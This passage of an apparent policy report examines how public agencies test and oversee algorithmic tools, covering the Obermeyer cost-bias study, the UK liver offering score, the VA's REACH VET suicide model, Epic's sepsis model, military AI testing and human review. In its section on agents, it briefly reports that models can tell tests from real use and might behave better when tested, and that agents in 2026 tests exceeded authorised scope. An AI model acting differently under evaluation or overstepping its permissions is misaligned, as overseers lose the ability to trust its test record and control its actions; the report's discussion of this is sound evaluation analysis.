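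*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* measured the size of the bias with a simulation that swapped the healthiest white patients above the cutoff for sicker Black patients below it, until patients at the margin were equally ill in both groups. This raised the Black share of the selected patients from 17.7% to 46.5%. The paper's abstract is easy to misread as meaning that 17.7% of Black patients got help.

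A hospital could hardly make such a swap, because it would have to select patients by race. Changing what the model predicts is more practical. Black patients made up 26.7% of the top 3% in a new model trained to predict the number of active chronic conditions, compared with 14.1% in a model that predicted cost. The software's maker then confirmed the bias in its own data on 3.7 million patients. It worked with the researchers to try a version that predicted a mixture of health and cost, which reduced the bias by 84%.

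Diagnosed conditions are also a proxy for illness. Someone who cannot get to a doctor does not get a diagnosis, so the better label probably still understates illness among people with poor access to care.

Cost was the wrong target here because hospitals used the score to find the patients with the greatest medical need. It is a reasonable target for an insurer whose programme exists to save money.

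The law now addresses part of this problem. In 2024 the US health department issued a rule that bars hospitals and insurers receiving federal money from discriminating through such tools. The rule also requires them to look for tools whose inputs measure race, sex, age and a few other traits. That search would have missed the cost software, because race was not an input. The general ban would still apply to it, but someone would first have to find the bias, which would require both the scores and the records.

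### The UK's liver score

In March 2018 NHS Blood and Transplant, which runs organ donation in the UK, began using a formula to rank patients for donated livers. According to the agency's *National Liver Offering Scheme*, the scheme matches livers nationally instead of regionally and helps place each one with the patient most likely to benefit. The agency expected more life-years from each year's transplants and fewer deaths on the waiting list. The formula covers only livers from brain-dead donors, and individual hospitals still allocate those from donors whose hearts had stopped.

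The ranking depends on the Transplant Benefit Score. PSC Support's *National Liver Offering Scheme introduced* lists some of its inputs, which include the patient's age, blood tests and time on the list, as well as features of the donor. From these, statistical models estimate how long the patient would live with this particular liver and how long without a transplant. Both estimates stop counting at five years:

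Transplant Benefit Score = expected days alive in the next five years with this liver − expected days alive in the next five years without a transplant

The five-year limit can favour the patient who would gain fewer years of life. In an invented example, a 30-year-old would live 3 years without a transplant and 40 with one. Her score is 2 years, because the formula counts only the first five of the 40. A 65-year-old would live 1 year without a transplant and 12 with one, so his score is 4 years. He gets the liver, although he would gain 11 years and she would gain 37.

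Seven patient charities object to this limit in a joint statement, PSC Support's *NLOS Review* (2025). They attribute it to a lack of longer-term data when the scheme began. They also quote Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), who modelled the score using records of patients assessed in Edinburgh. Patients aged 60 or over had about the same severity of liver disease as those aged 25 to 49, and the score's models predicted that both groups would live roughly 1,600 days after a transplant. Without a transplant, the models predicted about 260 days for the older group and 860 for the younger. The older patients therefore scored nearly twice as high. Some older patients who were not ill enough to join the waiting list would have outranked severely ill younger patients.

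Liver cancer caused a different problem. Many people waiting with a tumour have a liver that still works fairly well, so their blood tests suggest that they can wait. Meanwhile the tumour may grow until a transplant can no longer cure them. Surgeons take such patients off the list, so records of deaths on the list can understate this danger. In 2023 Attia, Rowe and colleagues wrote to *The Lancet* about what they called "implausible algorithm output". The charities say that NHS Blood and Transplant adjusted the formula to address an unintended consequence for cancer patients, and in April 2025 they were still asking whether the change had worked.

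The score also leaves out patients' quality of life while they wait. One patient, who had a transplant at 39, told the charities that they had waited more than three years and were too ill to work by the second year. The charities want the scheme to count quality of life, though they accept that it is hard to compare across diseases.

Even so, the scheme did much of what its designers intended. Allen, Taylor and colleagues (2024) evaluated it for NHS Blood and Transplant in *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom*, and found that in the first two years deaths on the waiting list fell and survival after transplant did not suffer. A five-year limit suits the aim of preventing deaths on the list, because it favours people who would otherwise die soon, but it is much less suited to maximising years of life. A longer limit would send more livers to younger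 patients, and some older patients would probably die as a result. Choosing between those outcomes is a value judgement, which the designers made, perhaps without meaning to, when they settled on five years.

NHS Blood and Transplant updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, according to its *National Liver Offering Scheme Ninety Month Review*, and then held a full review of the scheme. It presented draft recommendations to patients in September 2025. The review committee has since finished its work, and the agency's *Medical Director Bulletin* names Ian Rowe and Lisa Mumford to lead the changes. Rowe is one of the score's main critics and co-wrote both the Edinburgh study and the letter to *The Lancet*. The charities also asked for peer review of the calculation and a version that patients can follow, because it is unclear how much weight each variable carries.

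### False alarms and missed cases

Even a tool with the right target can produce mostly false alarms if it screens for something rare. Suppose a tool screens 1,000,000 people, of whom 1,000 have a dangerous condition. Its *sensitivity*, the share of people with the condition that it flags, is 80%. Its *specificity*, the share of people without the condition that it doesn't flag, is 95%. It therefore flags 800 people who have the condition and 49,950 who don't (5% of the other 999,000). Its *positive predictive value*, the share of flagged people who have the condition, is 800 ÷ 50,750, or about 1.6%.

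A supplier could truthfully call this tool 95% accurate, though a tool that never flagged anyone would be 99.9% accurate. If 100,000 of the million people had the condition, the same sensitivity and specificity would give a positive predictive value of 64%. An agency therefore cannot expect a positive predictive value measured in a specialist clinic, where many patients are ill, to hold for the general public.

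Lowering the threshold finds more true cases and creates more false alarms. The third row below shows the tool just described, and the last column compares each row with the one above it.

| Threshold | True cases flagged | True cases missed | False alarms | Positive predictive value | Extra false alarms per extra true case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very high | 100 | 900 | 200 | 33% | 2 |
| High | 500 | 500 | 9,990 | 4.8% | 24 |
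| Middle | 800 | 200 | 49,950 | 1.6% | 133 |
| Low | 950 | 50 | 199,800 | 0.5% | 999 |

(In the first row, the comparison is with flagging nobody.)

The best row depends on what a flag triggers. An agency should keep lowering the threshold as long as:

extra false alarms per extra true case < benefit of acting on a true case ÷ harm of acting on a false one

Suppose a flag triggers a phone call offering help, and the agency thinks reaching one person in danger is worth 500 unnecessary calls. It should choose the middle threshold, where each extra true case requires 133 unnecessary calls, rather than the low one, where each requires 999.

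Now suppose a health payer uses a tool with the same error rates to find treatments that will not work, and refuses them. Even at the very high threshold, two in three refusals would be wrong. To defend that, the payer would have to believe that avoiding one useless treatment justifies denying two patients a useful one. If a flag triggered an attack on a building, forces would hit two civilian buildings for every military one. None of the four thresholds is acceptable for that use, and the tool could at most help analysts choose where to look. (A targeting tool with old data also has a proxy problem, because a building's past use stands in for its present one.)

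By contrast, a low threshold makes sense for a warship's gun when no other aircraft are nearby, because an undetected missile can sink the ship, while a false alarm only wastes ammunition.

### The VA's suicide-risk list

REACH VET, a programme that the Department of Veterans Affairs launched in 2017, uses a flag to trigger an offer of help. Every month its model estimates each patient's risk of dying by suicide in the next 30 days. According to *Clinically Based Suicide Prevention*, a presentation by the VA researcher McCarthy, the programme flags the 0.1% of patients at each facility with the highest estimated risk. A coordinator then notifies a clinician, who reviews the patient's care and contacts them. Patients can decline the help.

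An early version of the model used 381 variables. Ronald Kessler, a Harvard professor, helped reduce them to 61, including recent suicide attempts, emergency visits and certain medicines, according to Government Executive's *Inside VA’s yearslong AI effort to uncover veterans at high risk* (2025). In slides from the launch, the Veterans Health Administration (2017) reported that clinical signs had identified only 30% of the patients in the top 0.1% of predicted risk as high risk, so the model added to what clinicians already knew.

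Harris, Finlay and Meerwijk (2025), in *Evaluating the accuracy of the Veterans Health Administration’s REACH VET*, applied the 61-variable model to five months of 2018 data on about 6.3 million patients. In an average month, 179 patients died by suicide. The model flagged 6,276 people, of whom three or four died by suicide, a positive predictive value of 0.054%. It missed 98.1% of the deaths, though flagged patients died by suicide at 19 times the rate of the others. Even a perfect model that flagged as many people would have had a positive predictive value of only about 2.8%, because there were far fewer deaths than people flagged.

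The results depend heavily on which outcome is counted and over what period. When Harris and colleagues counted suicide attempts as well as deaths, the positive predictive value rose to 5.2%, or 325 people a month, and the share missed fell to 85.5%. An earlier paper, *Evaluation of the Recovery Engagement and Coordination for Health–Veterans Enhanced Treatment* (McCarthy, Cooper and colleagues, 2021), followed newly flagged patients for six months and found that 0.28% died by suicide. That is about five times the 30-day figure, though the two groups of patients differ.

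These numbers are defensible for an offer of help, since a false alarm mostly takes up a clinician's time and the people on the list tend to be in serious trouble anyway. The missed deaths are more worrying, although VA has other ways of finding patients at risk, so a person the model misses may still be getting care. Flagging the top 1% would catch more of these people, but VA would have to contact about 63,000 people a month, and some coordinators already complain of large caseloads. Kessler suggests screening a different group. He told Government Executive that a model applied to recently hospitalised veterans would find three times as many people who later died by suicide, for the same money and effort. He was describing his own unfinished research, but if he is right, the choice of whom to screen matters more than the threshold.

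Measuring whether the outreach works is difficult because the model flags people when they are at their worst, and many would improve without a call. To account for this, McCarthy and colleagues measured how flagged patients changed from the six months before the flag to the six months after. They subtracted the change among patients in the next risk tier, whom VA had not flagged. They then subtracted the same difference for patients from 2014 and 2015, before the programme existed.

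After this correction, flagged patients had fewer psychiatric admissions and emergency visits. Those without a recent safety plan were about 8 percentage points more likely to get one. The probability of a documented suicide attempt fell by 5 percentage points. The estimated drop was only 2 points before adjusting for age and sex. That is a surprisingly large change from adjusting for two variables, so the size of the effect is less certain than its direction.

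Neither this evaluation nor a larger one found fewer deaths. Dent, Cooper and McCarthy (2025), in *The REACH VET Program and Mortality Outcomes Among Veterans at High Risk*, followed patients for up to two years. At two years, the estimated suicide risk was 8% lower with the programme, but the plausible range ran from 32% lower to 24% higher. They calculated that detecting a 10% difference over one year would require about 1.4 million patients, so the programme may save some lives without any study being able to show it. David Shulkin, the former VA secretary who pushed for the rollout, said research had shown the programme "saving veterans lives". The published evidence supports the more modest claim that VA's technology chief made to Congress, that the programme reduces suicide attempts.

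VA's latest revision of its suicide risk model followed criticism that the model neglected women's risk factors. In 2024 the news organisation The Fuller Project found that the model gave more weight to being a white man than to risk factors that mainly affect women. *Congress Pushes VA to Expand Use of AI to Flag Suicide Risk* (2025) reports that the model raised the scores of divorced and widowed men but did nothing equivalent for any group of women. The model also left out military sexual trauma and violence by a partner. Government Executive's *VA is updating its AI suicide risk model to reach more women* (2024) reports that Disabled American Veterans, a veterans' charity, had warned that the tool used retired servicemen as its baseline.

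In June 2025 VA put REACH VET 2.0 into use. It includes both kinds of violence and drops race and ethnicity. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's summary, *Predictive analytics to direct clinical attention to complex patients*, reports that its developers used 650 predictors and data on more than 7 million veterans from 2016 to 2019. The summary also reports better detection and equitable performance across demographic groups. The figures from Harris and colleagues describe the old model, and repeating their test on the new one would show how much has improved.

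The new inputs miss military sexual trauma that a woman has not reported to VA, so that trauma does not raise her score. One in three women veterans tells a VA clinician that she experienced it, but anonymous surveys suggest that more than two in three may have. Dropping race also does not guarantee equal treatment, since the cost software treated patients unequally without ever using race.

### What to check before launch

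To check the target, an agency can write one sentence describing the people it wants to find and compare it with the outcome the developer trained the tool to predict. For example, the agency may want to find the sickest patients, while the tool predicts which patients will cost the most. Staff can then repeat the Obermeyer team's analysis on a small scale by comparing how ill patients with the same score are across different groups.

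The agency needs to know who records the outcomes used as labels and which cases they miss. Reports from VA hospitals identify only about one in three suicides among patients in VA care, according to McCarthy. VA can use national death records instead. An agency without such records would end up with a model that predicts reported suicides rather than all suicides.

The effect of the time horizon is easy to test if the data go back far enough. The agency can rank the same patients over two, five and ten years and see whose rank changes. If one group rises or falls sharply, senior officials should choose the horizon openly and give their reasons. If the data don't cover enough years, they can set a date to look again.

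Subgroup checks should count missed cases and false alarms separately, and should cover age, sex and type of illness as well as race. The counts are often too small for precise estimates. Among VA patients involved with the courts or prisons, the model missed 82% of suicides, but with only three or four deaths a month, the true figure could be anywhere from 57% to 97%. *Retraining the veterans health administration’s REACH VET suicide risk prediction model* reports that retraining for these patients brought only small gains, none of them statistically significant. An agency with so few cases may have to pool several years of data or test against a more common outcome, such as suicide attempts.

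When an agency sets the threshold, it should write down how many false alarms it will accept for each extra true case, and whether it has the staff to follow up every alert. American agencies can record this in an impact assessment, which Nextgov's *VA’s AI suicide prevention tools aren’t meant to replace clinical interventions* (2025) lists among the federal minimum practices for high-impact AI.

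The approval should cover only one use. VA now uses the REACH VET list to decide whom to call. If another office used the same list, with the same model and threshold, to decide who may hold a particular job, it would turn away about 1,850 people for each one who would have died by suicide that month.

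## Testing a tool before use and monitoring it afterwards

Once an agency has chosen what a tool should predict and where to set the threshold, it has to find out whether the tool works on its own patients or in the war it is fighting. A supplier's accuracy figure is not enough, because it usually comes from records the supplier chose. The agency can collect better evidence in six stages. The first three put nobody at risk, so it makes sense to reject a bad tool during those stages.

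| Stage | What happens | What it cannot show | Stop if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrospective test | The developer or agency runs the tool on old records | Whether it works elsewhere or on live data | It barely beats current practice or a simple rule |
| External validation | Someone other than the maker tests it on other people, places or conditions | Whether staff will act on its output | Accuracy is below the agency's minimum, overall or for a large group |
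| Silent running | The tool works on live data, but staff do not see its output | Whether the output changes what staff do | Live accuracy is much worse than on old records, or there are more alerts than staff can handle |
| Limited trial | Some wards or units use the tool and others do not | Rare harms, and results at other sites | Outcomes do not improve, or staff miss its serious errors |
| Deployment with stated limits | Staff use the tested version for the tested purpose only | How it will perform after conditions change | Staff use it outside the limits |
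| Monitoring | The agency compares outputs with later outcomes | What would have happened without the tool | Errors pass the agreed limit, or nobody can measure them |

The agency should put numbers in the last column before it sees any results, because afterwards everyone who worked on the project has a reason to accept whatever the results are.

### The Epic Sepsis Model

Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that can kill within days, and early antibiotics save lives. Epic, which makes the patient-record software in many American hospitals, offered those hospitals a model that scored each inpatient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds used it. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. The AUC is the probability that a model scores a random patient who develops sepsis higher than a random patient who does not, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

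*External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles, Donnelly and colleagues, 2021) reports the best-known outside test of the model. The test covered 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan from December 2018 to October 2019. The model's AUC was 0.63, based only on scores from before sepsis began.

At a threshold within the range Epic recommended, the model flagged 6,971 stays, or 18% of the total. Only 843 of these involved sepsis, a positive predictive value of 12%. The model missed another 1,709 sepsis cases, two-thirds of all those in the hospital. Of the 843 patients it correctly flagged, 183 had not received antibiotics in time, so alerts could have sped up treatment for at most those 183. If doctors had checked a patient at every alert, they would have had to evaluate 109 patients to find one who developed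 sepsis in the next four hours.

Epic objected that the researchers had not tuned the model to the hospital, as a customer would before using it. But changing the threshold cannot raise the AUC, which is calculated across all thresholds, so the lack of tuning explains little of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's own figures.

A more likely explanation is that the model partly detected doctors' suspicions. Its inputs included orders for antibiotics, which a doctor usually writes after starting to suspect an infection. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran et al., 2024) examined this using data from about 77,000 Michigan patients. The model ranked sepsis patients above others 87% of the time when scores from the whole hospital stay were counted. That fell to 62% for scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53% for scores from before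 a doctor had ordered a blood culture, when a warning would have been most useful.

Results elsewhere were also poor. Ostermayer and colleagues (2024) tested the model on 145,885 visits to two county emergency departments in Texas. It caught about 15% of sepsis cases, and its median warning time was zero.

In 2022 Epic overhauled its sepsis model, changing the definition of when sepsis begins and advising hospitals to train the model on their own patients before using it, the health news site STAT reported at the time. Local training is sensible, but it makes outside evidence harder to use. If every hospital trains its own version, a good result in Michigan is weak evidence that the version in Ohio works, so each hospital has to do its own validation.

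### Silent running and trials

Old records can make a tool look faster than it is. A blood test result may be recorded under the time the nurse drew the sample, even though it reached the ward two hours later. In a retrospective test, the model then gets the result two hours earlier than it would on live data. Silent running exposes such problems and shows how much work the alerts would create. At Michigan's rate, staff would have had about 22 newly flagged patients a day, fewer than three of whom had or would develop sepsis.

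Silent testing raises an ethical problem because the tool may correctly flag a patient whom staff, who can't see the alert, then treat too late. That patient still gets the usual care, and before a trial nobody knows whether the alerts do more good than harm. On those grounds, a silent period is easy to defend if it lasts a few months but not if it lasts several years.

Only a trial can show whether alerts help patients. Adams, Henry, Sridharan and colleagues (2022) studied another sepsis tool, TREWS, which monitored about 590,000 patients at five American hospitals. Among 6,877 sepsis patients whom it flagged before treatment, the death rate was 3.3 percentage points lower when a clinician confirmed the alert within three hours. But this compares quick responses with slow ones, and doctors may respond slowly because a case is confusing or the ward is overwhelmed. Either could raise the death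 rate even if the tool made no difference. Some of the researchers also had a financial interest in the company that sells TREWS.

Boussina, Shashikumar, Malhotra and colleagues (2024) compared sepsis patients before and after two emergency departments in San Diego switched on a tool called COMPOSER. The death rate fell by 1.9 percentage points. A before-and-after comparison avoids the problem of slow doctors, but its result also includes the effect of anything else that improved in the meantime.

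Randomised trials give stronger evidence, and one tested Epic's model. Tarabichi and colleagues (2022) randomly assigned 598 emergency patients in Cleveland to care with or without the model's alerts, which went to pharmacists as well as doctors. With the alerts, patients got antibiotics after a median of 2.3 hours instead of 3.0. They also spent more of the next 28 days alive and out of hospital (24.1 days compared with 22.5). The trial was small and took place at one hospital, but it suggests that a model with a low AUC can help if the alert reaches someone who will act on it. A failed validation should stop a general rollout, but a hospital may still reasonably test the tool in a small trial with a different threshold or different staff.

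The largest randomised trial tested a much simpler tool, an electronic sepsis alert that used only breathing rate, blood pressure and alertness. Arabi and colleagues (2024) introduced it in random order on 45 wards in Saudi Arabia, covering about 60,000 patients. In-hospital deaths within 90 days were about 15% lower with the alert. Anyone selling a more complicated sepsis model should have to show that it does better than those three signs.

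### How treatment distorts later data

After deployment, the agency can no longer measure accuracy simply by comparing predictions with outcomes. Suppose a tool flags 500 patients, 100 of whom would develop sepsis without extra care. Its positive predictive value is 20%. If doctors act on the alerts and prevent 40 of those cases, the records will show 60 cases among 500 alerts, or 12%, and the tool will seem to have got worse because its alerts helped. If the developer retrains the model on these records, the 40 patients will count as false alarms, and the model may stop flagging people like them.

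The error can also make a tool look more accurate than it is. Some definitions of sepsis count blood cultures and antibiotics as evidence of the disease. An alert prompts doctors to order both, so some false alarms may be recorded as sepsis. If that happened to 30 of the 500 patients and doctors prevented no cases, the tool would seem to be right 26% of the time.

The best protection is to withhold alerts for a small random group of patients, who get the usual care. Their outcomes are free of both distortions. Once a trial shows that the alerts save lives, withholding them becomes hard to justify. The agency can then ask doctors who have not seen the scores to judge a sample of charts. This removes some of the distortion, but the doctors cannot identify the cases that treatment prevented.

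A tool can also become less accurate because the world, the data or users' behaviour has changed, which is called *drift*. Wong, Cao, Lyons and colleagues (2021) counted alerts from Epic's sepsis model at 24 hospitals as COVID-19 reached the United States. Total daily alerts rose by 43% while the number of patients fell by 35%. Many COVID patients had abnormal vital signs like those of sepsis, and the developers had trained the model before the disease existed. The University of Michigan switched its alerts off in April 2020. Hospitals can count alerts the same day, while outcomes can take weeks, so a sudden change in the count is a good early warning, although it does not reveal the cause.

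### Chat tools without a test

To follow these stages, an agency must know which tool it is testing. This is harder with the chat tools used at the Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), because each prompt (the instruction a user types) gives them a different job. Staff had shared 135 prompts on an internal app, and the VA Office of Inspector General classed 79 of them as clinical. VA had not centrally evaluated the prompts or their output.

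The inspectors cited a study by Asgari and colleagues (2025) of clinical notes written by AI. About 1.5% of sentences contained invented information, and 44% of those inventions could have affected diagnosis or treatment if nobody corrected them. At that rate, roughly one in five 30-sentence notes would contain a serious invention. The notes also left out 3.5% of the relevant sentences. Asgari and colleagues used their own prompts and found that the wording affected the error rate, so VA's rate could be much higher or lower. Testing the tool on a few hundred past visits would give a reasonable estimate.

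VA leaders told the inspectors that they had put rapid access ahead of safeguards they thought impractical. One said the guidance was to "push risk management down to the lowest reasonable level". The inspectors' own use of Copilot shows that safeguards can be practical. They reviewed interview transcripts and other evidence using standard prompts that colleagues had evaluated, and checked the output against the originals. VA could likewise give its clinicians tested prompts without taking the tools away.

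Monitoring was no better. VA's patient safety system receives about 180,000 reports a year, but the inspectors found no mention of AI when they searched it. The search could have missed problems, because the reporting form had no category for AI and staff may record what happened to the patient without knowing or mentioning that a chat tool wrote the note.

VA OIG first warned of the risk in January 2026, in its *Review of VHA's Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026). VA aims to finish its fixes, which include performance tests before deployment, by April 2027. The tools will have changed by then. For example, neither tool could search the web at the time of the review, but VA has since enabled web search in Copilot. A test done before that change would not cover notes that draw on web pages.

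VA has been more careful with Ambient AI Scribe, its purpose-built note-taking tool. After pilots, the department plans to expand it gradually and wants a department-wide contract in 2026, according to Robles (2026), in *VA to gradually expand medical AI scribe following successful pilots*. A gradual rollout is a safeguard only if the department measures errors at each new hospital and is prepared to stop the expansion.

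### Why combat is hard to test for

External validation is harder for armed forces because they rarely know where they will fight next. In 2021, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, Major General Daniel Simpson described an experimental Air Force tool that was good at finding a missile from one angle. He estimated that it was right about 25% of the time when the Air Force gave it pictures from a different angle. It still reported 90% confidence, so an officer who saw only that figure would have had no reason to doubt it.

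Enemies also try to make the tool fail. In *Four Battlegrounds* (2023), the defence analyst Paul Scharre describes an American test of a system for detecting people. Engineers spent six days training it on marines walking around in front of it. Eight marines then tried to reach it undetected, and all of them succeeded. Some somersaulted, two hid under a cardboard box, and one dressed as a fir tree. The engineers had trained the system on people who were not trying to hide from it, but a real enemy would try to hide.

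Autonomous drones that American start-ups sent to Ukraine made frequent errors, and Russian forces could foil them with fairly basic jamming, according to *The Business of Military AI* (Toh and Ayoub, 2026), published by the Brennan Center for Justice. A tool that passes a test against today's jamming may fail next month because the enemy can study it and adapt. Hospitals also face drift, but without an opponent deliberately causing it.

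A force can test some aspects of a targeting tool before relying on it. It can hire a team to play the enemy and let that team break the rules of the exercise. It can also run the software during a campaign while analysts choose targets without seeing its proposals, then count how often it proposes hospitals, schools or other sites that the analysts know they must not attack. This would give a minimum error rate before anyone acts on a proposal. These tests take time, though, and Hegseth's 30-day goal for getting new models to the forces leaves little for them.

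### Who does the Pentagon's testing

In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress, published a review of responsible AI in the Pentagon. The department had reported 378 uses of AI by February, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*. The auditors surveyed one official from each of ten projects, including tools that identify targets, process surveillance and support tactical decisions. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* gives the main results:

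- six officials said their teams had identified risks with using the tool in operations
- four said the project's requirements were not aligned with the department's six tenets for responsible AI
- three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the tool after deployment

Tests are meant to find risks, so the first result is less worrying than it sounds. It would be more worrying if the other four teams had not looked for risks. The answers about monitoring are the most troubling, since a project without a monitoring plan may not collect the records needed for monitoring. Ten projects are too few to estimate a rate for all 378, and some were at an early stage. Most of the ten had taken at least first steps towards the tenets, which come from a 2021 memo and are not binding.

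The Pentagon's Responsible AI Division, which is meant to help these projects, had filled only three of its ten posts in February 2026, and officials told the auditors that they were unlikely to fill the rest during a restructuring. A council where the military services discuss such problems did not meet from late 2024 until August 2025. By April 2026, 29 of the 64 tasks in the department's 2022 plan for responsible AI were incomplete, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). The department agreed to deal with the staff shortage and give the council a charter, but as of 22 October it had done neither.

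The Pentagon's independent testers have also lost staff. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation checks whether weapons, with or without AI, work under realistic conditions. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered it to cut its civilian posts from 126 to 30, according to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026). The posts in GAO's table add up to 89 before the cut, but both sources give 30 afterwards and 45 after a partial recovery.

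The office's oversight list fell from 265 to 173 programmes in a year. Some of the programmes removed had finished testing or been cancelled, so the drop overstates the loss of oversight. In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), the remaining staff told auditors that they each had more programmes, some in fields they did not know well. In particular, they lacked expertise in electronic warfare, which includes the jamming that defeated the drones in Ukraine.

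Oversight is thinnest for the Pentagon's fast-track weapons projects. In February 2026 the office oversaw 15 of roughly 110 of them, although Congress had given it $10.6 million in 2024 to cover more. Its staff feared that the services could use the fast-track route to avoid tests required by law. GAO's *Weapon Systems Annual Assessment* (2026) found that 18 of 40 programmes had entered the route since 2018 with immature technology.

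The auditors found a greater risk of undetected faults but no confirmed case of one reaching troops. Hegseth openly accepts some of this risk. In November 2025 he said the department meant "to increase acquisition risk in order to decrease operational risk". That can be right for a cheap drone that the army replaces every few months, because its failures are visible and soon corrected. It is much less convincing for targeting software, because a failure may look like a successful strike until someone identifies the dead. Directive 3000.09 requires realistic tests of autonomous weapons but does not provide the staff to run them.

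### General-purpose models and agents

Suppliers of general-purpose models often cite scores on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions with known answers. A public body needs to know how well its own staff or patients will do with a model, which can be very different from how well the model answers benchmark questions.

In *Clinical knowledge in LLMs does not translate to human interactions*, Bean, Payne, Parsons and colleagues (2025) compared how well chat models identify medical conditions on their own with how well people do when using them. They gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and where to seek care. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using the same models did so in under 35% of cases, no better than people who used whatever method they liked. Many left out important details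 or did not pick the right answer from the model's suggestions. The models date from 2024. Newer ones may ask better questions, but that would need to be tested with real users.

*Agents*, models that carry out tasks in several steps with tools such as email or a database, are even harder to test. Small error rates add up over a long task. If errors are independent, an agent that gets each step right 99% of the time would complete 50 steps without an error only about 60% of the time. Silent running also works less well, because an agent's second step depends on the result of its first. Testers have to either let it act or simulate the responses of everyone it deals with.

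As with Utah's acne prescriptions, a short clean record cannot rule out rare failures. The agent must complete about 30,000 runs without doing anything dangerous to rule out a dangerous-failure rate above 1 in 10,000. At that rate, a payer that used the agent for a million claims a year could still have 100 dangerous failures annually.

A clean test record may also not carry over to real use. Needham and colleagues (2025) found in *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* that leading models could tell tests from real use much better than chance, though not as well as people. Such a model might behave better in tests. In several 2026 tests, agents went beyond the scope their operators had authorised.

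An agency should test the whole system it plans to use, including the model version, instructions, tools and permissions, and repeat the tests when any of these changes. It can start by letting an AI agent read records but not alter them, then allow actions that staff can undo. If the agent takes even one unauthorised action in a few hundred runs, the agency should pause the rollout until engineers have found the cause. Technical limits on what the agent can access matter more than its test record, because they still hold when it does something the testers never saw.

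## Designing human review that catches errors

An agency can test a tool before launch to learn how often it is wrong. The number of those errors that harm someone depends on the catch rate, the share that reviewers detect and correct. Agencies rarely measure this rate, and most rely on a rule that a person must check the output. In experiments, people who check a tool's output correct some of its errors, accept others, and sometimes replace a right answer with a wrong one. How often they do each depends heavily on how much time they have, what they see and when they see it.

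### Ben Green's case against relying on oversight

Green (2022), in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, examined 41 policy documents that call for people to oversee the software governments use. Twenty of them restrict decisions made "solely" by a machine, a condition that an agency can meet by having an official click a button. Others require that the official be free to disagree with the tool, or that the oversight be "meaningful", which none of them defines precisely. His argument has six steps:

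1. Governments permit risky tools on the condition that a person oversees the decisions.
2. This condition protects the public only if people can tell a tool's good outputs from its bad ones.
3. Most of the evidence suggests that people can't do this reliably.
4. The condition therefore leaves much of the harm in place.
5. It also reassures officials and voters, who accept tools they would otherwise reject, and it shifts the blame for errors to frontline staff.
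6. A requirement for human oversight can therefore help a bad tool into use without making it any safer.

Some of the evidence for the third step comes from police and courts. Police in London who used live facial recognition judged its matches correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule risk scores that recommend releasing a defendant before trial, and some studies found that these decisions were harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same score. Reviewers are also likely to struggle because noticing a tool's errors is harder than making the prediction themselves. An agency usually buys a tool because it predicts better than the staff do, then asks the same staff to notice when it is wrong.

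Green illustrates the fifth step with the case of a Black man in Detroit whom police arrested because of a false facial recognition match. The police chief blamed "sloppy" detective work, and the three companies behind the system also blamed its users. Yet the chief had said the system was wrong 96% of the time. With a tool that inaccurate, the detectives were doing nearly all the work of identifying suspects, and the people who had chosen the tool were not the ones disciplined.

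The claim that people can't oversee algorithms is too sweeping. Green himself cites an evaluation of a child-protection tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where staff overrode many of its errors, and some of the clinical trials described below also favour human reviewers. Even a reviewer who misses most errors can be worth having. In the invented health agency discussed earlier, catching 7% of the tool's errors was enough to pay for the review. Green could fairly answer that no legislature has defended human oversight on the basis of such a low rate.

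His claim that oversight rules help bad tools get adopted is plausible but harder to establish. It rests on revealing cases, and nobody knows whether Detroit would have refused the software if the law had not let a detective have the final say.

Green would still allow human review, but he wants agencies to justify a tool in two stages before they use it. The agency first explains in writing why the decision suits an algorithm and why this algorithm is good enough, and gives evidence that the planned oversight works. The public then reviews the document, and the agency may not use the tool until the document is approved. Where a decision needs a lot of discretion and the tool is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. Where a decision needs little discretion and the tool has passed rigorous tests, the tool can do most of the decision-making. In cases between these, people should keep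 deciding without the tool unless a trial shows that it improves their decisions.

A written justification can become a formality as easily as a signature can, but outsiders can check a claim in it such as "our reviewers catch 60% of errors" far more easily than a promise that a human is in the loop. Public approval is hard to arrange for secret targeting software, so a legislative committee or an independent test office could give approval instead, if it had enough staff.

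### Clinicians who receive wrong advice

Automation bias leads to errors of commission, such as when a doctor follows a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, such as when a doctor overlooks a tumour because the software did not mark it.

The review *Augmentation or erosion* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82% and 46%.

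The study did not use a real AI product, and its error rate, 12 wrong suggestions in 40, is probably far higher than a hospital would tolerate. These limits do not make the result an overestimate, because radiologists who had worked for a year with a tool that was nearly always right might check it even less. Earlier research summarised in *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) found more automation bias when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. An agency should therefore expect its reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors as its tool improves. The improvement can still be worthwhile. If the tool's error rate falls from 5% to 1% and the share of errors caught falls from 60% to 20%, the wrong decisions that take effect drop from 20 to 8 per 1,000 cases.

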